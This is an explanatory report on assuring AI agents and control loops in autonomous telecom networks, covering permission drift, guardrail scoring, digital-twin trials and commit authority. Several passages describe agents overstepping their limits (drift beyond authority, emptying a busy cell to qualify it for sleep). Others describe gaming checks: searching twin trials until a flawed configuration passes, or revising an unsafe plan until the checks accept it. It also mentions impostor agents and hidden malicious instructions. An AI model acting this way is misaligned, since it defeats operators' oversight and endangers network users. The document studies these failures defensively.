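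Rules work best for direct conflicts, because the controller can detect that two requests concern the same parameter. Restoring an earlier configuration can also help with indirect conflicts, but only after some customers have had worse service. Implicit conflicts are the hardest for both O-RAN and 3GPP, because nobody can write a rule about a connection they don't know exists.

### Decisions that are safe alone but not together

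Belter and Głąbowski argue that approving each decision separately cannot make a network safe, because decisions that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Suppose two cells cover a railway station, and a separate energy-saving loop manages each. At midnight, each loop calculates that the other cell can carry the remaining traffic and switches its own cell off, which leaves the station without coverage.

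An approved decision may also no longer be justified if the network changes before it is carried out. Belter and Głąbowski describe an energy loop that plans to switch off a carrier, a band of radio frequencies that a cell uses. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a cell has two carriers that can each serve 100 users. At 22:00, the cell has 60 users, so the system approves a plan to switch off one carrier at 22:15. At 22:10, another loop forecasts 150 users because a concert is about to end. The plan would now leave 50 users without service, even though both loops worked correctly.

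One proposal would add an assurance layer between the loops and the network to keep checking whether approved decisions are still valid. The idea builds on the Simplex architecture from safety-critical engineering, in which a simple safety controller takes over from an advanced controller when it detects unsafe behaviour. A network needs a more elaborate design because its many controllers act at different speeds and change the conditions for one another.

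In the proposal, each decision has three parts:

*d* = (*a*, *α*, *δ*)

Here *a* is the action, *α* is the set of assumptions that make it acceptable, and *δ* is the set of things it depends on, such as resources and other loops. The decision is valid at time *t* only if the network's current state satisfies *α* and *δ* has not changed beyond acceptable limits. In the concert example, *α* includes "no more than 100 users". The forecast breaks this assumption, so the earlier approval is no longer valid.

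The layer could then modify, delay or reject the action, or roll it back if the loop had already carried it out. In Belter and Głąbowski's example, the layer lowers the carrier's power instead of switching it off. The choice depends on the loops' priorities, the possible harm, how reversible the action is and how much time remains.

Learned models do not usually list their assumptions, so the layer would have to collect them in other ways:

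- The operator can specify fixed limits, such as a minimum capacity.
- The layer can record the state of the network when the loop made its decision.
- Tools for explaining AI models can estimate which inputs influenced the decision.
- Past results can show the conditions in which similar decisions worked.

When this information is incomplete, the layer would initially treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. This is cautious, but network conditions change constantly. If a decision depended on 20 independent conditions, each with a 5% chance of changing before execution, the layer would have to reconsider about 64% of decisions. Wider tolerances would reduce this percentage but could let unsafe decisions through.

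An operator could instead let only one loop control each parameter, which is simpler and would prevent the two loops from reversing each other's power setting. This would not protect the railway station, where each loop controls a different cell, so the operator would also need a rule that covers both cells, such as always keeping at least one on.

Belter and Głąbowski conclude that existing approaches lack a unified way to assure combinations of loops. They do not discuss TS 28.567, whose coordination entity already compares plans with one another and with earlier actions, so the gap is smaller than their review suggests. Their proposal still adds two important things. First, it includes the assumptions behind each decision. TS 28.567 lets an operator set general conditions for when a loop may act, but the four fields of its action plan do not include these assumptions (clause 6.3.21.2).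 Second, their layer sits between the loops and the network, so it could block an action that a loop in 3GPP's recommended arrangement could carry out despite a refusal.

The proposal may be difficult to apply to fast loops, since the checks have to fit within each cycle:

*T*(decision) + *T*(assurance) + *T*(enforcement) ≤ *T*(control)

If a loop has ten milliseconds per cycle and needs six to decide and two to act, only two remain for the checks. Belter and Głąbowski suggest running quick checks before an action and deeper analysis in the background. If the layer cannot resolve a conflict in time, it would reject the lower-priority action and let the higher-priority one proceed. This keeps the network responsive, but the higher-priority action could be the harmful one.

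To avoid comparing every pair of loops, the layer could analyze only loops that share resources or other dependencies. Belter and Głąbowski present an initial architecture and formal model but have not yet evaluated them experimentally. They call for tests on programmable mobile networks and digital twins to measure how much delay each check adds as the number of dependencies grows.

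## How the set of permitted actions can change after approval

Action-space drift, a change in the set of permitted actions, can undermine an operator's approval of an agent or control loop even if the decision-making model stays the same and nobody breaks a rule.

### New tools, new combinations and wider effects

These invented examples show the main forms of drift:

| What changes | At approval | Later |
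|---|---|---|
| The agent gains a tool or interface | An energy-saving agent can read traffic figures and put cells to sleep | Engineers add a transport controller to the agent's tool server, so it can also reroute traffic |
| The agent combines permitted actions in a new way | An agent may move phones to neighbouring cells, and may put a cell to sleep if it has fewer than five users | The agent empties a busy cell so that the cell qualifies for sleep |
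| The same action affects more of the network | A repair agent may restart a router that serves 12 base stations | The operator merges two sites, and the router now serves 60 base stations, including a hospital's |

In the router example, the agent's command and permission are the same as on the day of approval. Only the network has changed, so checking the permission again would not detect the change.

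Adding a tool also creates new combinations of actions. An agent with 20 actions can arrange them in 8,000 sequences of three steps (20³). One more action raises this to 9,261 (21³), and an engineer who tests the new tool on its own examines almost none of the 1,261 additional sequences. Most of them will be harmless, but the operator cannot easily predict which ones the agent will use, because an AI agent decides at run time which actions to take, which tools to use and which other agents to work with (draft published through the IETF, 2026).

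Operators are already giving agents new connections. TM Forum reported a live demonstration in which Vodafone linked an agent system for its enterprise architects to an agent run by TM Forum. These agents produce analyses and diagrams, so the risk is small. A similar link between network agents could let one operator's agent trigger changes in another company's equipment.

### ETSI's loop that redesigns another loop

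Some frameworks make such changes a design goal. In ETSI's study GR ZSM 021, the proactive loop redesigns the ordinary loop, which ETSI calls reactive, roughly like this:

1. The reactive loop runs as usual, using responses that its designers prepared.
2. A "reflection" function interprets the data with the help of stored knowledge and updates predictive models, such as a digital twin.
3. The self-awareness function, which assesses whether the network is fulfilling its intents, also looks for risks.
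4. New knowledge that the reactive loop is inadequate triggers the proactive loop.
5. The proactive loop reasons about possible causes, and its choice-making function selects a goal, for example by comparing costs and benefits.
6. The proactive loop changes how the reactive loop decides and acts. The results add to the stored knowledge, which can trigger another redesign.

A redesign can also change what the loop perceives, how it analyses data and how it carries out its decisions (clause 4.1). In ETSI's example of the stuttering video, suppose the reactive loop can at first only reroute traffic. The proactive loop infers that phones are switching too often between two cells, so it gives the reactive loop control of the handover settings. This may well stop the stuttering, but the operator tested the reactive loop without this control, and a bad setting could drop calls on a nearby motorway.

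Clause 4.3 of version 1.1.1 includes no approval or test between the redesign and its use. ETSI does recommend guardrails, such as a maximum cost for each service's scaling operations, and a way to trace what redesigns were based on (clause 7). A guardrail outside both loops would still apply after a redesign, when a test of the original loop might not. However, rules written for a loop that reroutes traffic may not mention handovers. The operator could instead list the permitted actions and block everything else. This would stop the handover change until somebody approved it, but it would also prevent the unattended adaptation that ETSI wants.

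### Agents that create agents

The network itself can also create new agents, since the NGMN Alliance's glossary entry for level 5 includes the "autonomous creation of new agents or logic". But NGMN wants operators to test each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before it joins a system of several agents. If the network creates an agent during an outage, shortening this test to avoid delaying the repair could cause operators to miss a dangerous flaw.

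Sections 3.1 and 4.4 of NGMN's paper, version 1.0, do not specify which permissions a newly created agent should receive. It could inherit its creator's permissions, so that no new kind of action becomes possible, but limits on each agent may still no longer protect the network. For example, if an agent that may put two cells to sleep creates nine copies of itself, the ten agents together may put 20 cells to sleep. The operator would need a limit on the combined total for all ten agents.

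### Proving the right to each action

NGMN's paper proposes that each agent have a verifiable identity, a narrow role and only the permissions that role requires. It also proposes that the operator grant access just before the agent needs it and set it to expire on a timer, so that no permission remains after the task.

NGMN also wants an agent to break an intent down into specific technical actions and prove it has the right to carry them out. An agent restoring coverage in a valley might name three actions: reading the alarms at site 7, restarting a radio unit there and raising the power of a neighbouring cell. It would need a valid permission for each. If it also tried to restart site 9, the system would block the attempt. NGMN presents this as a way to prevent "agent drift", meaning an agent exceeding its authority.

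Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas, who led NGMN's project, told Fierce Network that agent identity is essential for live networks with several agents, because without it operators might have unapproved agents whose actions nobody can trace. They said it is not essential for every proof of concept, particularly one with a single agent. NGMN does not know how far operators have implemented agent identity.

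Identity is also harder to manage when agents pass work to one another. If a fault agent asks a radio agent to restart a cell, the system has to establish whose authority the radio agent is using. According to ITU, existing identity frameworks mainly serve people and static services and do not fully cover this kind of delegation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

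NGMN's reputation scheme could contribute to drift, because agents with good records can gain more access. For example, an agent that spent a year safely adjusting antenna tilts could gain permission to restart base stations. An operator could avoid this by keeping a separate record for each type of action and starting a new record when a tool changes.

### Catalogues and protocols

An agent must find out what tools and other agents can do before using them. NGMN proposes a capability catalogue that lists each agent's role, skills, domains, version, availability, policy constraints and conditions of use. The information should be authenticated, up to date and auditable. An operator could compare the current catalogue with the one it approved to see what has been added.

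Two general protocols connect agents to these capabilities. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) links agents to one another (Linux Foundation, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*).

With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an agent's software asks a server for a list of tools. Under the protocol's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this list no longer varies from one connection to another, which should make it easier to compare with an approved version. But the list can still change over time, and according to the protocol's developer documentation, the agent's software receives notices of changes only if it has opened a channel to listen for them. Comparing lists also misses a tool that keeps its name and description but behaves differently after an update.

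With A2A, each agent publishes an Agent Card, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a file that states who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address, so that work goes to the wrong agent. The Foundation explains in another article that a digital signature on the card helps prevent this. The signature helps show where the card came from, but it does not show that the agent's abilities are safe.

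The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lets agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. This protects suppliers' trade secrets but can hide drift. Suppose a radio agent often asks a transport agent to free capacity on a link. The transport agent used to do this by delaying backups, but its supplier has since given it a tool that moves customers' traffic to another route. The radio agent's requests can now disrupt those customers, even though its tools and permissions and the transport agent's card haven't changed.

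Vodafone already runs MCP servers in production. TM Forum's *How telcos are building safe environments for AI agents* reports that Vodafone allows only servers it has verified, keeps a catalogue of them and sends agents' requests through a gateway that enforces access rules. Vodafone has also found that small agents with narrow tasks work better, because larger ones fail to "stay on track".

### A telecom version of A2A

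TM Forum is developing A2A-T, a telecom extension of A2A, in document IG1453. TM Forum describes three additions. Task-T gives tasks a standard structure so agents from different suppliers interpret them the same way. Event-T lets agents subscribe to events in other domains. Negotiation-T settles the target and checks feasibility before work begins.

Sources disagree on whether telecom needs its own version of the general protocols. GSMA's *AI Agents Transforming the Telecom Landscape* argues that telecom agents differ from general ones because they act on physical infrastructure under strict timing and safety constraints. Lester Thomas of Vodafone told TM Forum that the industry should instead contribute improvements to the general protocols. Task-T's precise structure helps with drift because "restart radio unit 7B" is much easier to check than a free-text request.

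Operators and suppliers are testing A2A-T in Agent Fabric, one of TM Forum's collaborative trial projects (Catalysts). Agents in the trial carry out "playbooks", processes the operator has approved in advance. A gateway blocks communication the rules do not allow, and a permanent log records each exchange between suppliers' agents. In June 2026, the project demonstrated three scenarios, including repairing faults across the radio and transport networks, with equipment or software from seven suppliers.

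According to TM Forum's *Agent fabric*, one aim of the project is to let operators add agents without integrating each one separately. An agent can also search for a partner by capability instead of relying on connections that engineers set up beforehand. This makes the system more useful, but a new entry in the registry can extend what many existing agents can request. The trial evaluates agents both at design time and while they run, but the public description does not say whether a new entry triggers another evaluation of the agents that can now call on it.

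Linux Foundation Networking (2026) hosts OpenAN, an open-source project that includes software for A2A-T, a registry of agents and a workflow design tool. The project's target for commercial verification is 2027, so operators have time to decide how agents should be added to the registry.

### TM Forum's security guides

The full texts of two TM Forum guides, GB1087, *Agentic Interaction Security in Telecommunications*, and IG1463, *Security Considerations for Agentic AI in Autonomous Networks*, are not public, but public descriptions outline their contributions. The project behind GB1087 provides a common policy language that software can read and apply "without a human in the loop", according to TelecomTV's *TM Forum advances AI Native Blueprint* (2026). An operator could then write a rule once, such as "no restarts near hospitals", and apply it to agents from several suppliers. IG1463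 lists security risks of agents, according to NGMN Alliance's survey of the field.

A Catalyst called Zero-trust agents for Autonomous Networks builds on IG1463. TM Forum includes "scope creep" among the risks that the project addresses, alongside impostor agents and malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input. The project combines four elements:

- Identity controls admit only approved agents.
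- Policy checks compare every action with defined limits.
- Observability tools show what agents are doing across the network.
- Evidence records support later audits of critical actions.

The project demonstrated the approach at a TM Forum event in June 2026 and aims to move agents into production "in hours". That may be enough time to verify an agent's identity and permissions, but leaves little time to study how its actions combine with those of other agents.

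In an academic review, Frolov and Diahilieva (2025) conclude that TM Forum's framework specifies thoroughly how to achieve autonomy but not how to detect when an AI goes beyond its programmed objectives.

### What permission checks miss

The controls work best against new tools and much less well against the other forms of drift:

| Control | New tool | New combination | Wider effect of the same action |
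|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for each action | Blocks the tool until somebody grants access | Allows it | Allows it |
| Short-lived access | Limits how long the agent can use the tool | Limits how long the agent has to act | Requires a new request, but not a new look at the effects |
| Capability catalogue | Lists the tool | Does not show it | Shows it only if entries include effects |
| Approved playbook | Excludes the tool until somebody changes the playbook | Prevents it within that playbook | Allows it |
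| Audit log | Records use of the tool | Records the steps afterwards | Records the command, but not necessarily the people affected |

Permitted actions can combine badly. Suppose a town has ten cells, each with 40 users and room for 100. An agent may move up to 50 users at a time to a neighbouring cell with enough room, and it may put a cell to sleep if fewer than five users remain. It moves all 40 users from one cell to the next and puts the empty cell to sleep. After it does this five times, it has saved a lot of energy, and all 400 users still have service.

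However, the town's spare capacity has fallen from 600 users to 100. If a train arrives with 150 passengers, 50 of them cannot connect until the sleeping cells wake up. The agent had permission for all ten actions, so checking each one would have revealed nothing wrong.

The operator could prevent this by limiting the combined effect, for example by requiring spare capacity for at least 300 more users across the town. The agent could then put three cells to sleep but not a fourth. A playbook that fixes the order of the steps could also prevent it, but a strict playbook reduces the flexibility that operators want from agents.

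For the router, the operator could base the permission on an action's effects instead of naming a command. If the agent may restart only routers that serve 15 base stations or fewer, the system will refuse the restart once the router serves 60. This depends on an accurate record of which base stations use the router, and somebody has to update it whenever engineers change the network.

### When growth should trigger a new assessment

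Several documents contain checks that could help when an agent's catalogue or a loop's control scope grows:

| Document | Status | Nearest provision |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI GR ZSM 021 V1.1.1, clauses 4 to 8 | Informative study | Guardrails and traceable redesigns |
| NGMN Alliance paper V1.0, chapters 3 to 5 and Appendix B | Position paper | A sandbox test for each agent before deployment, and certification, especially for critical changes |
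| 3GPP TS 28.567 V19.0.0, clauses 6.4.1 and 7.9 | Binding on suppliers that claim conformance | A comparison of loops' registered scopes to find conflicts |
| TM Forum GB1087 and IG1463, public descriptions | Guides | A common policy language and a list of risks |

None of these provisions requires a new safety assessment when the catalogue or control scope grows. NGMN comes closest, since an operator could treat a powerful new tool as a critical change and recertify the agent. But NGMN does not define "critical", and its paper is not binding. 3GPP's comparison could show that a loop's larger scope overlaps with another loop's. If no other loop controls the added cells, the comparison may show no conflict, even if one of those cells is the only one covering a hospital.

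ITU-T may eventually add requirements. In June 2026, its security study group received ITU's *Proposal for new work item XSTR.sg.aai* (2026), which concerns security requirements for future agent-driven mobile networks.

In the meantime, an operator could write its own rule. At approval, the operator would record the agent's tools, their versions and the largest number of users each action could affect. A new tool, a new version or a large increase in the number of users affected would suspend the relevant permission until somebody had assessed the change, including how it combines with the agent's other actions.

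The main objection to assessing every update is the workload. If agents use 200 tools and suppliers update each one monthly, engineers would have to assess about ten changes every working day. According to TM Forum, architects at Telenor Sweden expect operators to separate services that can make changes from those that can only view information. If only 30 of the 200 tools can change the network, engineers would have to do only about three full assessments every two working days, and could give the other tools a quicker check that their data are still accurate.

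## Checks on an action before and during execution

Permissions determine which actions an agent may take, but whether a particular action is safe depends on the state of the network at that moment. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) describes an energy-saving rApp that proposes to switch off a cell because it has no traffic. The rApp has read the traffic correctly, but the cell is the only one that carries emergency service in its area.

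### From model output to live network

The proposal goes through several stages before it affects anyone, and an operator can place a check at each:

| Stage | Cell 12 | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Data arrive | Traffic count of zero | Is the count recent, and do other sources agree? |
| Model produces an output | "Switch off cell 12" | Is this a valid instruction for a real cell? |
| Prediction | A digital twin simulates the area without the cell | Does the twin match the current network? |
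| Decision | The management system approves or refuses | Does the change break a rule? |
| Translation | Software turns the output into a command | Does the command match the approved change? |
| Execution | The cell stops transmitting | Do measurements stay within limits? |
| Afterwards | The area runs without the cell | Should the system restore it? |

Sharma, who works at Ericsson, argues that networks currently skip the middle of this chain. A management function translates the model's output straight into a configuration change, a policy or a radio control message. If the model has made a mistake or an attacker has tampered with it, the faulty output reaches the live network.

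### Trying a change on a digital twin

3GPP specifies digital twins in TS 28.561, which binds suppliers that claim conformance. The current edition is ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Management aspects of Network Digital Twins* (2026), V19.2.0. A twin can simulate the network with mathematical models, for example of how users move, or emulate it by running a network function's real software.

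To test the proposal for cell 12, an engineer or another program creates a job that states which part of the network to copy and what to change. The twin collects measurements, alarms and configurations from the live network, models the change and returns a report. Each result in the report has three mandatory fields (clause 6.2.1.3.9), shown here with invented content:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
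| Network state | 03:00, no users in cell 12 |
| Network configuration | Cell 12 off |
| Observations | Energy use down 6%, average speed unchanged |

The twin's report has no field for a verdict. Clause 5.2.1 limits twins to supporting decisions, and they do not configure the live network themselves. In this example, the change could be dangerous even if every prediction were accurate, because nobody requested a prediction of emergency coverage. If the report showed a loss of coverage, a person or a rule would still have to reject the change. If a twin predicted a 1% chance of losing coverage, somebody would have to decide how much risk the energy saving justifies.

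3GPP suggests using digital twins to evaluate high-risk operations such as policy changes and software upgrades (clause 5.2.2.2). A twin can also test which cells an energy-saving function groups together and how far they overlap (clause 5.3.2.4), which might reveal that no other cell covers cell 12's area. However, all the requirements in clause 5 use "should", and clauses 4 to 6.2 of V19.2.0 do not oblige anyone to run a trial before a high-risk operation. An operator that wants to require a trial has to do so in its own procedures. 3GPP is drafting a further study of digital twins, TR 28.883.

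A twin can also be out of date. Constantly copying data could congest the network, so 3GPP lets the twin's user control how often the twin collects data. If a twin updates every 15 minutes and a neighbouring cell fails just after an update, the twin will keep showing coverage that no longer exists. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that a twin can give a false sense of reliability unless its assumptions and the time of its last update are explicit.

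Repeated trials can lead to specification gaming. Under clause 5.3.2.3, a system can try one configuration after another in the twin until the results meet the operator's requirements. If it tried 10,000 configurations, none of which would work in the live network, and the twin wrongly passed one in 1,000, the system would have about ten passing configurations to choose from. Testing the chosen configuration in a second twin with a different design, or on a few live cells, would catch many of these errors.

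### Guardrails before and after the decision

The NGMN Alliance recommends placing a policy engine between two guardrails. The input guardrail checks that a request is safe, valid and secure before the policy engine evaluates it. The output guardrail checks the final command, because an agent can generate a wrong command even after a sensible decision.

For cell 12, the input guardrail could confirm that the request comes from an approved rApp and concerns a real cell. The policy engine could apply a rule against switching off the last cell with emergency service. If the decision was to switch off cell 21 instead, the output guardrail could check that the command does not name cell 12 by mistake.

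Fixed rules are fast and predictable, but they cover only the dangers that people anticipated. Independent reviews can find other problems, but they take time, and a large network may make thousands of changes a day. Sharma therefore proposes a scheme called Guard Rail Validation, which checks riskier actions more thoroughly.

### Scoring the risk of an action

The scheme scores each proposed action on six dimensions, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

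*S* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₆*d*₆

Here *d* is the score on a dimension and *w* is its weight. Operators can change the weights, but with Sharma's defaults the maximum is 21. Cell 12 scores as follows:

| Dimension | Range | Weight | Score for cell 12 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 (one element) to 4 (whole network) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of action | 0 (read data) to 4 (shut down) | 1 | 3 (deactivate) | 3 |
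| Service | 1 (simple connected devices) to 4 (emergency) | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Agent's autonomy | 0 (advisory) to 2 (autonomous) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 (immediate) to 2 (irreversible) | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Recent pattern | 0 (normal) to 2 (oscillating, or many agents at once) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **12 or 13** |

The total determines the check:

| Score | Level | Check |
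|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low | Carry out the action and log it |
| 5–8 | Medium | Compare it with allowed ranges and hard limits |
| 9–12 | High | Ask one independent validator |
| 13 or more | Critical | Ask three validators: two must agree, or all three for emergency services |

A validator can be another machine-learning model, a set of rules or a lookup of the network's state. It returns "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain". If any validator returns "disagree" for a high-risk action, the system blocks the action. If a validator returns "uncertain", the operator's policy determines whether the system delays the action, reduces its scope or escalates it.

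The scheme also protects against some forms of cheating. An agent cannot validate its own output. The management system determines the type of action from the network's data model, so a malicious agent cannot disguise a shutdown as a harmless read. The scheme logs each decision, and Sharma also intends the log as evidence for regulators.

### Twelve points or thirteen

In Sharma's own walkthrough, restoring cell 12 is assumed to take some time, so the proposed action scores 1 for reversibility. The walkthrough does not print the total, but the scores add up to 13, the lowest score in the critical band. Three validators therefore assess the proposal. The rule-based validator agrees because the cell has no load. The other two disagree, one because no other cell provides emergency coverage and the other because the change would break a commitment to minimum coverage. The system blocks the action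 and notifies the operator.

If the operator had classified the switch-off as immediately reversible, the score would be 12 and the system would use only one validator. The rule against acting without unanimous agreement on emergency services would not apply, because it covers only the critical band. If the system chose the first validator, it would switch off the cell. If it were equally likely to choose any of the three, the area would lose emergency service one time in three.

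Sharma does not define how fast "immediate" is. A two-minute restart might seem immediate to an engineer but not to someone trying to call an ambulance. Other classifications also affect the score. In a network without slices, the service score defaults to 2, the score for ordinary mobile broadband. Cell 12 would then score 9 or 10, because the calculation would no longer include its emergency role.

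Operators will also feel pressure to raise the thresholds. Sharma expects routine energy saving to proceed "unimpeded", but an autonomous agent that switches off an ordinary broadband cell scores at least 9 (1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 0), so every such action would need a validator. If an operator found this too slow and raised each threshold by one point, an ordinary cell scoring 9 would need only a range check, but cell 12 would drop from critical to high.

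A hard rule avoids this problem. Sharma suggests "never deactivate the last cell serving an EMERGENCY slice" as a rule that a simple validator could use. An operator could check every action against this rule before calculating any score, so that no choice of weights or thresholds would allow an action to deactivate that cell. Scores would then determine only how much scrutiny the remaining actions receive.

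The scheme also handles missing validators poorly. If too few validators answer about a critical action, it falls back to a single validator. If no sufficiently different validator is available for a high-risk action, it falls back to a range check, and if nobody has defined a range, the action passes. Elsewhere, Sharma requires the system to escalate high-risk and critical actions when no validators are available. These rules conflict, and only escalation is safe for cell 12.

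The pattern score also has a gap. Sharma's algorithm checks for oscillation by comparing an agent's output with its earlier outputs. It would miss two control loops that keep reversing each other's power setting, because each loop always moves the power in the same direction.

Sharma proposes a reduced version for xApps, which have too little time to consult outside validators. It checks each action against stored limits, sends any action outside them to the slower controller and looks for suspicious patterns only after execution. Sharma acknowledges this is less safe than the full scheme. Neither version has been through a trial, and Sharma recommends first running the scheme in a logging-only mode to calibrate the thresholds.

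### What the standards already check

Some standards place a check between a model's output and its use, but these checks are weak. Sharma's claim that no standard does so is too broad.

The claim is consistent with two functions in TS 28.105, 3GPP's specification for managing machine-learning models. Clause 3.1 of ETSI's edition, V19.3.0, defines emulation as evaluating a model before deployment, and deactivation as disabling the inference capability of a whole function. Neither lets an operator block a single bad output while allowing the others. According to Sharma, who cites the later V19.5.0, the specification's inference reports measure a model's performance but cannot block its decisions. The two definitions alone do not rule out a check elsewhere in the specification.

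In TS 28.567, which Sharma does not discuss, a coordination entity can reject a control loop's plan before execution. But this check is optional, can be ignored, and covers only conflicts between loops. If no other loop needed cell 12, the entity might detect no problem.

Digital twins offer another way to check an action before execution. Clause 4.2 of TS 28.561 names AI inference functions among the possible users of a twin, so a model's output can be tested on the twin before it reaches the network. The test is optional, and its result does not include a pass or fail judgement.

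Sharma reports that O-RAN's security working group rates tampering with a model's outputs as a high-impact threat. The group recommends monitoring but does not specify what to monitor, how to recognise an unsafe output or what to do about one. Sharma hopes to standardise Guard Rail Validation through 3GPP's SA5 group, which would fill part of this gap.

### When the evidence expires

To catch proposals that have gone out of date, Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *WirelessOpsAgent*, built a system that checks whether current data still support an action at the moment of execution. One of its tests is the age of each measurement:

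*t* − *t*ₖ ≤ *δ*ₖ

Here *t* is the current time, *t*ₖ is the time of measurement *k*, and *δ*ₖ is the greatest age the operator accepts for that measurement. A calculated value is as old as its oldest input. If software calculates a cell's load now from a ten-minute-old traffic count, the result is already ten minutes old.

The system works in four steps:

1. It records the available measurements, with their sources, units and times, before the language model sees them.
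2. The language model proposes an answer and an action. An integrity monitor then checks whether the data behind the proposal are recent, in the right format and units, from a known source and free of conflicts.
3. The system repairs what it can, for example by converting units, and recalculates only the values that depend on the repair. It then checks them again.
4. An action governor applies the action, waits for newer data, retries an unavailable source, escalates the case or abstains.

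Lu and colleagues tested the system on 600 constructed cases with faulty data. The tasks involved radio calculations, dividing capacity between slices, and moving phones between cells. In 200 cases the right response was to act, and in 400 it was to wait, retry or escalate. These results are for the model GPT-5.4-mini:

| Version | Unsafe actions, out of all cases | Safe and complete actions, out of the 200 cases that called for one |
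|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 49.0% | 25.5% |
| Full system | 7.8% | 72.5% |
| Without the integrity monitor | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| Without the action governor | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Without conflict and freshness checks | 35.5% | 72.5% |
| Without repairs | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Integrity monitor only | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Removing either the monitor or the governor raised the rate of unsafe actions to about 69%. The governor acts on the problems the monitor finds, so neither is much use without the other.

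The 7.8% probably overstates the danger, because 39 of the 47 cases it represents came from a scoring flaw that treated harmless disagreements between data sources as serious conflicts. For the other four types of fault, the system took 8 unsafe actions in 480 cases, or 1.7%.

With the monitor alone, 50 of the 200 cases that called for action ended in a safe and complete action, compared with 145 for the full system. The monitor-only version nearly always chose the right type of response, so most of the shortfall probably came from plans with errors that the monitor allowed and the full system would have repaired, rather than from excessive blocking. Those errors would also explain why the monitor-only version had a higher rate of unsafe actions.

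However, blocking safe actions creates extra work for engineers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full system withheld 6 of the 200 actions it should have applied, or 3%. If an agent proposed 10,000 safe changes a day, engineers would have to review 300 of them at that rate. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 25 hours of work a day, and engineers under that pressure might start approving changes without reading them.

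These results come from a benchmark rather than a live network. The governor's rules also closely resemble those that Lu and colleagues used to label the correct responses, so high accuracy was easier to achieve. The system relies on accurate timestamps and source labels, so a faulty clock could make old data look new. It might not protect cell 12 either, because the traffic count there was recent and correct. That requires a rule about emergency coverage.

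### Separating proposal from commitment

Zhang and colleagues use the term "commit authority" for the power to approve a change to the live network. They argue that a language model should be able to propose changes but not approve them. Language models are good at interpreting requests, combining evidence and drafting plans, but a plan's plausibility is not evidence that it is safe.

Separating the proposer of an action from its checker helps most when the two make different mistakes. If 5% of proposals are unsafe and an independent check misses a tenth of those, 0.5% of all proposals are unsafe and still pass. If one model does both jobs and repeats its own errors, that figure could reach 5%.

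In the architecture that Zhang and colleagues propose, the model writes a proposal that an engineer or program can inspect. The proposal should state which resources the change affects, which assumptions it relies on, what result to expect and when to reverse the change. Checks outside the model then test whether the proposal is correctly formatted, complies with policies and is authorised. Existing controllers carry out approved changes, and a record links the original request to the outcome.

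A rejected proposal goes back to the model with feedback. This helps the model correct mistakes, but it also lets the model keep revising an unsafe plan until a version that is still unsafe passes the checks. An operator could limit the number of attempts and have someone review proposals that pass only after several rejections.

*Mnemosyne* (2026) applies the same separation to software workflows in general. A language model proposes an action, and a fixed program checks it against declared constraints and the current state. If the action passes, the program adds it to a permanent log and updates the state that later checks use. The same proposal in the same state always gets the same result, so engineers can test the program thoroughly. But the program can enforce only declared constraints, so it would let the rApp switch off cell 12 if nobody had declared a constraint for emergency coverage.

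Some network systems already check actions before carrying them out. Zhang and colleagues report that Confucius, which has run in production for two years with more than 60 applications, validates each workflow before any step that could change the network. In OSS-GPT, an experimental system, a person validates every operation that creates, updates or deletes a service. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support giving language-model agents full authority over operational networks.

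The main drawback of these checks is delay, which fast radio control cannot tolerate. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping language models in slower supervisory work and leaving fast control to conventional controllers or small learned models with timing that engineers can bound.

### Staged rollout and rollback

Some faults appear only on the live network, so an operator can introduce a change in stages. For example, it could apply new handover settings to ten of 1,000 cells for an hour, then to 100, and then to the rest. If the new settings double the number of dropped calls, the operator will probably notice while 99% of the cells still have the old settings.

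A small first stage can easily miss rare faults. Suppose the new settings break one call in 5,000, and the ten cells carry 1,000 calls in the first hour. The chance of seeing even one failure is:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 18%

The operator would have to wait longer or include more cells, and either would expose more people to the fault. Test calls can help when engineers know which kind of call is at risk.

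If measurements cross a limit, the system can automatically restore the earlier configuration. NGMN wants standards bodies to treat rollback as a "first-class" requirement and wants actions that could affect service to be reversible "where necessary". It also recommends that anomaly detection trigger containment and rollback when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

Rollback would be little help for cell 12. The cell had no traffic, so switching it off would cause no dropped calls or fall in average speed. The first sign of trouble could be a failed emergency call, and the network might not record that call if the phone cannot reach another cell. An operator therefore needs to check coverage before the change, or trigger the rollback on a loss of coverage rather than failed calls.

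Restoring the old configuration also does not undo the effects of the new one. Dropped calls are not recovered, and other loops may have adjusted their settings to the new configuration. Before a rollback, the system should check whether the old settings still suit the current network.

### A simpler controller in reserve

The assurance layer that Belter and Głąbowski propose builds on Simplex, a design in which a simple controller takes over from an advanced one. Simplex is attractive for learned models because engineers don't have to prove that the advanced controller always behaves well. Lu and colleagues cite a 1998 article by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan on the design.

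A monitor has to make the switch early enough for the simple controller to keep the system safe. Suppose a learned model puts cells to sleep to save energy, and the simple controller just wakes them all up. If waking the cells takes *T* minutes and demand can grow by at most *g* users a minute, the switch has to happen while the remaining spare capacity is at least:

*g* × *T*

If the number of users grows by 20 a minute and the cells take five minutes to wake up, up to 100 people could be without service if the monitor waited until all capacity was in use.

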